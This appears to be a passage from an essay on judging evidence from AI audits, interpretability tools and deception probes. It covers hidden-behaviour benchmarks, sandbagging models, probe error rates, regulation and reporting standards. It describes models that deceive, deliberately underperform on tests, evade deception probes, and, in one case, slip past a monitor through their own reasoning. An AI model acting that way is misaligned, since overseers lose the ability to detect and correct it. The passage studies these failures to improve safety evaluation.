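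*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, was a broader comparison and less favourable to internal tools. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly opposing AI regulation. Asking the models about these behaviours doesn't reveal them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but an auditing agent did best with tools that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own but didn't help the agent find the behaviour, so a tool's score in isolation doesn't show that it will improve an audit.

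Planted behaviours can also be harder to detect when the people planting them try to avoid detection. In a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The other team couldn't reliably tell which ones, even with access to activations. Training the models on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability, but sometimes improved honest models too.

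Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to look for those behind the new behaviour. They found that this helped an auditor uncover backdoors and other planted traits. The method requires a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor examining a company's newest model may not have. Their models were also built to contain a fault, as in the other games, and a fault recently trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually.

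### Deception probes and rare events

A deception probe is meant to monitor a model in use and flag when it is lying. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B, partly with pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. They tested them on scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately failed a test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered the probe insufficient as a defence.

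Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The probe raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 honest answers.

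Running the alarms through a second probe can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 47% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, mistakes are often related. If both probes react to villains in short stories, the second won't remove the false alarms those stories cause.

The 95% is the more doubtful number, because measuring it requires answers correctly labelled as deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, since the model may be mistaken. If researchers instruct it to lie, it is obeying them, and may represent that differently from a lie told for its own purposes. In an invented scenario,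 it may be role-playing.

Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while acting in ways consistent with knowing that it wasn't. After running experiments and reading its activations, Anthropic described this as biased reasoning. Somebody building a test set for deception probes would have to decide whether to label those sentences honest or deceptive, and a wrong label would make a probe look better or worse than it is.

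A model might also learn to evade the probe. Henry cites experiments by Luke Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though the attackers needed access to the probe or control over training. If a probe was tested on models that weren't trying to hide anything, its detection rate may therefore be lower on models that are.

### Finding a problem and finding none

One well-supported example is enough to show that a problem exists. In the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, suppressing a few representations of evaluation awareness brought misconduct back, so the experiment didn't need to find them all. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been through "unlearning", training intended to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and evidence that it was still there was enough to overturn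 what the models' poor test results had suggested.

The claim that there is no problem depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the audit never reports a goal that isn't there. This is how much a clean result should change that estimate:

| Chance that the audit finds a hidden goal if there is one | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
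|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The 13% and 42% are the success rates of Anthropic's auditing agents. An audit with these success rates would be well worth running because it often finds a real problem, but finding nothing would hardly change the estimated risk. When the success rate is unknown, as it is for most goals that nobody deliberately planted, there is no way to tell which row of the table applies.

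The same applies when a probe raises no alarm. In the example with a million answers, a 95% detection rate leaves five deceptive answers among those without an alarm, or about one in 198,000. If the probe catches only 20% of real deception, 80 remain, or about one in 12,400, which is barely better than the one in 10,000 without a probe.

Anthropic's search for incidents is an example of a search with known coverage, although it covered transcripts, not activations. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan did not include a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Readers can therefore see what was searched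 and that the search could find known cases. Finding all four is a weak test, since a method that misses half of all incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. Still, few claims that something is absent from a model's activations include even this much information.

Small samples cause a similar problem in ordinary tests. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios, but its true misconduct rate in such scenarios could still have been as high as about 3%, even if it had never suspected it was being tested.

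### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as Claude, to document how they designed, trained and tested them. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, so the public may never see it. Developers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and describe the methods and results. These duties have applied since August 2025.

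Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must document each system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is designed to optimise. They must also make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

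None of these provisions requires a developer to identify circuits, interpret features or probe for deception. The text around "general logic" concerns design choices, which a developer can describe without examining the model's internals, though the phrase could also be read as requiring an account of what the trained network computes. A company may include analyses of the model's internals in its file, and the disagreement Mahale found between equally defensible circuit analyses then becomes a practical problem. The Act doesn't set a standard for how faithful or complete such an analysis must be.

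It does let the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, either when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model through technical means that include source code. That power could cover examining the model's activations.

### The scanner and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most optimistic case for inspections in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on researchers achieving it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei wanted more people to work on the problem because he worried that powerful AI might arrive before such a scan.

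The next month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking molecules. A model fills terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of it, including the rare cases that are often the dangerous ones. They add that a decade of work has produced almost nothing of use. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

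The argument about rare cases is a strong objection to declaring a model safe after an inspection, but a much weaker one to using inspections to find faults, since an auditor with a specific question doesn't need a summary of the whole model. The steering of Sonnet 4.5, four months after the article, also counts against the claim that the returns were "roughly nonexistent".

Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly count part of that success as support for their own approach. They favor looking inside models from the "top down", by reading and altering patterns across many neurons, and a direction obtained by subtracting activations is such a pattern. They suggest that Amodei's comparison to an MRI supports them, because a scan shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron. They mainly object to reverse-engineering networks from their smallest parts, an approach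 that Anthropic's own team has now moved away from somewhat.

Neel Nanda once shared that ambition. By 2025, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, he thought its most ambitious form was probably dead. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". He still considers inspections useful as one of several layers of defence, provided that they give some signal and don't fail in the same cases as the other layers.

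*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability by immediate results favours tools that improve a score over tools that provide understanding. It gives the example of activation verbalizers, whose descriptions of a model's thoughts may be fabricated and can't be traced to specific parts of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods for this reason, but a company reading thousands of descriptions a day couldn't check each one this way.

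Nanda's condition that the layers fail in different cases is also hard to verify. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%, but if they fail on the same attacks, they still miss 10%. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated and raised no alarm. A probe on the activations wouldn't have taken that text as input. But if the reasoning had also led the model to believe the systems were simulated, the activations might have reflected a sincere belief, and a deception probe would have missed the attack too.

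## What evidence a decision should require

The EU's AI Act doesn't say how good an analysis of a model's internals has to be before anyone relies on it. A short argument could supply part of a standard:

1. Approval of a release should rest only on evidence with a known error rate for that use.
2. A figure alone gives no error rate.
3. A figure alone should therefore carry no weight in approving a release.

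The error rate covers both how often a method misses a problem that exists and how often it reports one that doesn't. "A figure alone" means a plot, example panel or circuit diagram without any test of the method that produced it.

### Objections to the argument

Under the first premise, a test's error rate must be known but need not be low. A decision-maker can allow for a test that misses 30% of problems, provided that figure is known. Other safety evidence can also fall short of this standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials. Behavioural tests should be held to the same standard, and their shortcomings don't justify exempting pictures from it.

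Kaur's formula shows why missed problems and false alarms both matter. Suppose an inspection reports a problem in a share q₁ of dangerous models and a share q₀ of safe ones. A clean result then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. If q₁ stays at 90% but q₀ is 85%, they fall by only a third. If both are 90%, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged, even though the method finds nine out of ten dangerous models. Kaur wrote the formula for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, and leaves interpretability to later work, but it applies equally to any inspection that either reports a problem or doesn't.

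The second premise has apparent exceptions. For example, a reader could estimate an error rate from a histogram by counting the prompts on the wrong side of a threshold. But that estimate comes from the counts, which a table could show just as well, and it holds only for prompts like those in the histogram.

The "no weight" conclusion is better understood as a rule for approvals than as a claim that pictures contain no information. By Kaur's formula, a clean-looking plot should count for something if safe models produce one even slightly more often than dangerous models do. But nobody has measured how often either happens, and the developer chooses which plots to publish. A developer with fifty plots can probably find a clean one for any model.

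The rule still allows people to act on a warning. If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. If an unusual cluster in a plot raised the chance of danger to 2%, that would be reason enough to wait while someone investigated it. Developers might stop making plots if any plot could delay a release indefinitely, so a time limit on the investigation would help.

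Rare dangers are the hardest case. Suppose a model does harm in either 1% or 0.5% of trials, and a tester initially considers the two rates equally likely. After 915 trials without harm, the odds that it is the more harmful one fall to 1 to 100. For rates a tenth as high, the tester needs 9,204 such trials, and for rates a hundredth as high, 92,097. At still lower rates, Kaur considers this testing infeasible and thinks developers should rely on other evidence.

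If an inspection flags 90% of models that have a problem and 10% of models that don't, three independent clean results reduce the odds of a problem by a factor of 729. Auditors can estimate these rates by planting problems instead of waiting for them to occur, but someone has to show that the planted problems resemble the real danger. If nobody can, the error rate remains unknown and the inspection can't support approval. The developer may still have other grounds for a release, such as strict limits on what the model can access. Requiring a known error rate has a real drawback, because it may rule out every inspection now available for the rarest dangers.

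### Matching the evidence to the use

Evidence used only to decide whether to investigate further can meet the lowest standard, because the investigation will test it. A striking example or an odd feature label is enough if it is easy to check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends setting a time limit for open-ended exploration and then testing the result on an objective task. It gives two weeks as its team's own target and says the ideal length will probably vary.

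Explaining an incident requires an intervention and at least one rival hypothesis. Suppose a model deletes a log file while features labelled "concealment" are active. It may have been hiding something or freeing disk space. If suppressing the features stops the deletion, they affect the behavior, but they might represent deleting files for any reason. A better test is to rerun the task many times with a log that contains nothing incriminating. Deletions should become rarer if the model was hiding something and continue if it was freeing space.

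Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, so further looking and weighing can't tell them apart, but a magnet can.

A claim of safety needs the most evidence because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Seven requirements would each prevent a particular error.

A decision should require **randomly drawn examples, with denominators**, so that readers don't take the strongest examples for typical ones. The denominator also has to count the right unit. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of responses, out of 1,640, that were judged more harmful. Readers can therefore work out the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response,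 which matters more to users.

The evidence should include predictions on unseen inputs, which expose explanations that fit only the data they came from. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the Spanish masculine "el". In its training data, every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which wouldn't. Both explanations fit all the training data, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would distinguish between them.

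A decision should require researchers to fix their analysis plan in advance, so that they cannot choose a method because they like its result. The plan should name the score, the threshold, the prompts and the result that would count as failure.

A decision should require comparisons with **simple baselines**, including random networks. Without them, a complicated method can get credit for something a text search or an ordinary probe would also have found.

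**Independent repetition** guards against lucky runs and mistakes specific to one team. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different person or random seed.

Testing a method on models with deliberately planted problems shows whether a clean result means that the model is sound or that the method misses problems. Auditors also need sound models in the test set to measure false alarms. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities but almost never report how often their tests detect those abilities. The planted problems must also be realistic. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a poor test set but fail on strategic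 deception.

**Releasing data and code** lets outsiders find errors that the authors missed. Where publishing everything could help people misuse a model or evade its monitors, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes controlled disclosure. Under this proposal, authors would have to make more limited claims if they disclose less.

None of the seven is necessary for starting an investigation. A reasonable division for the other two uses would be:

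| Requirement | Explaining an incident | Claiming safety |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples with denominators | Whenever a feature label matters | Always |
| Predictions on unseen inputs | Always | Always |
| Plan fixed in advance | For the deciding experiment | Always |
| Simple baselines | Always | Always |
| Independent repetition | If the explanation will change policy | Always |
| Planted problems | If the explanation relies on a detector | Always |
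| Data and code | For the investigators | For independent reviewers at least |

### No misses in 300 trials

Suppose auditors plant 300 lies and their detector catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit on the miss rate is therefore just under 1%, because at any higher rate a perfect run of 300 trials would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

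The limit is much weaker if the trials aren't independent. For example, the auditors might have written 12 scenarios and made 25 versions of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. That leaves about 88 effective trials and a limit of roughly 3.4%. If all 25 versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 12 trials and the limit is 22%.

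The calculation also covers only lies like those in the test. A detector that catches every lie about insider trading could still miss every lie about computer code, and more insider-trading trials would not reveal this. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

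False alarms need the same treatment. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Even if the test has produced no false positives in 13,000 tests, most of its positive results could be wrong. If the true false-positive rate is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using the upper limit in later calculations as though it were the best estimate. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 300 successes is 1/302, or 0.33%. Someone who knows how similar detectors have performed can make a better estimate, and the paper argues for using all such information openly. This is sound advice for a decision-maker, but a developer could choose an optimistic prior in its own safety case, so it should also publish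 the upper limit calculated without a prior.

### A proposal for continuous review

Someone has to apply these requirements, however good they are. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of interpretability papers at any time. Users would debate guidelines for experiments and revise them in light of new evidence. A tool would link each claim to the results it depends on, and warn anyone following the claim if one of those results failed.

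Their main example is the dispute described earlier over how small networks learn group operations. A platform might have made the conflict between the first two papers visible sooner, but somebody would still have had to do the new research that resolved it.

They also sketch a grading system, from A to E, for claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. A program would estimate how much performance drops when each connection is removed, combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, and convert the score into a grade using cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. The grade could mislead readers who take it as a measure of overall quality. In the earlier example of two redundant units, a circuit containing only one of them is minimal but leaves out half the mechanism.

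A separate, broader checklist uses a language model to mark whether a written account of a circuit provides clear evidence on ten points, including tests on held-out data, interventions and comparisons with null models. A toy account of the name circuit in GPT-2 small passed eight. It failed on repeating the search with different random seeds and on checking what happens when two components are equally good candidates for removal. The model doing the marking is given only the written account, so a persuasive description of a bad experiment could pass.

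Their imagined medical audit goes further, because the auditors rerun the experiment. A model labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not, and a study claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors confirm the data, baselines and main plots, but notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". Patching a component might raise this from 20% to 30% but also raise "not urgent" from 40% to 60%, with other words making up the rest. "Not urgent" would still be twice as likely as "urgent", so patching the component wouldn't have changed the decision. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new study.

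That example relies on the logit difference as the better measure, but Wu and colleagues criticised that measure for exaggerating small effects. Always favouring either measure would sometimes lead to the wrong verdict. Reporting both, along with how often the model's answer changes, would be safer.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the field may seem too young for standards, but argue that early drafts would at least reveal where researchers disagree. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating a pass as proof. They had not yet recruited users. Recruiting them may be the biggest obstacle, because checking other people's work does little for one's career. They propose giving reviewers public portfolios that employers might come to value.

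### Reporting rules in medicine and psychology

Medicine has long used such lists. STARD, first published in 2003, lists what a study of a diagnostic test should report so that readers can judge its bias and relevance. According to *STARD 2015*, several evaluations found that reporting improved by an average of only 1.4 items. In *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, compliance with STARD rose from 65% to 74% for one type of heart scan and from 62% to 79% for another, but stayed at about 72% for the third.

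Making the STARD reporting checklist compulsory helped, though not enough. *Has the quality of reporting improved* compares 66 studies from before and after a journal required it. Scores rose significantly, but the median across all 66 studies was only 18.5 of 29 items. Authors often left out the details that matter most here, including whether they had set the threshold for a positive result in advance.

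Merely asking for a checklist may achieve almost nothing. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* covers 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. For half of them, researchers were asked to complete a checklist. No manuscript in either group complied fully with the checklist, and only one item, on animal husbandry, improved. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* describes checklists that didn't match the papers they accompanied, but it also cites better results from a group of Nature journals that made a checklist mandatory.

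*Practical routes to preregistration* explains that for a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data, so a disappointing result can't lead it to reject the paper. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 registered reports were negative, against 4% in 152 ordinary articles. A gap that large is hard to explain without some bias in the ordinary articles, though the researchers may have chosen riskier hypotheses for registered reports.

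Fixed plans do not seem to make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports, whose plans are set in advance, with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

Filing a plan without such a review has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower.

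Parapsychology is an unusual test of preregistration because most scientists doubt that psychic abilities exist. If they are right, every positive result is an error, much like a probe's success on random labels. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found that 46.6% of hypotheses were supported in ordinary parapsychology papers, compared with 16% in studies from a registry whose staff scrutinise every plan. If there were no real effect, the usual 5% significance threshold should produce support for about 5% of hypotheses, so even the registered studies may have had flaws that a plan can't fix. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than registration. Wiseman and Watt think registries work only when someone examines the plans closely, and note that about a third of registered clinical trials report a different main outcome from the one they registered. An AI regulator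 that asked for a plan would therefore also need staff to compare it with the final report.

### An invented audit report

Suppose an outside firm audits a new model for deception and sends the developer a report with seven statements.

1. *"A UMAP plot of the model's activations shows no separate cluster of deceptive answers."* This should carry no weight. The auditors would need to say how often the same kind of plot reveals a cluster in models known to deceive.

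2. *"The twenty strongest examples of feature 4,102 all involve deception."* This is a reason to study the feature. Before using the label, the auditors should draw 200 of the feature's activations at random and count how many involve deception. They should also draw 200 deceptive answers and count how many activate it.

3. *"Suppressing this feature reduced deception in our role-play test from 40% to 12%."* The intervention might help to explain an incident, provided that suppressing random features has less effect and the model still answers competently. A model reduced to nonsense would also deceive less. The original 40% needs an explanation too, since the model may have been acting out a part or may have a real tendency to deceive.

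4. *"Our probe caught all 300 planted lies and flagged 1% of ordinary chats."* This is the best evidence in the report, because it includes both kinds of error. But the auditors made the 300 lies from 12 scenarios, so the upper limit on the miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 22%. They also instructed the model to lie, and it may represent lies of its own differently.

5. *"The probe raised no alarms in 50,000 real conversations."* At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it should have raised about 500 even if every conversation was honest. Zero suggests that the probe or its threshold doesn't work properly on real conversations. The auditors present this as reassurance, but it should prompt an investigation.

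6. *"A second analyst reran our code and obtained the same results."* This makes a slip in running the code less likely. It doesn't test the scenarios, the labels or the choice of method, all of which the second analyst inherited.

7. *"We conclude that the model is not deceptive and recommend release."* The evidence doesn't support this. The auditors could say that their probe missed none of 300 instructed lies from 12 scenarios, that it appears to malfunction on real conversations, and that they haven't measured its performance on lies the model tells for its own purposes. They should withdraw the recommendation until they have found out why the probe raised no alarms.
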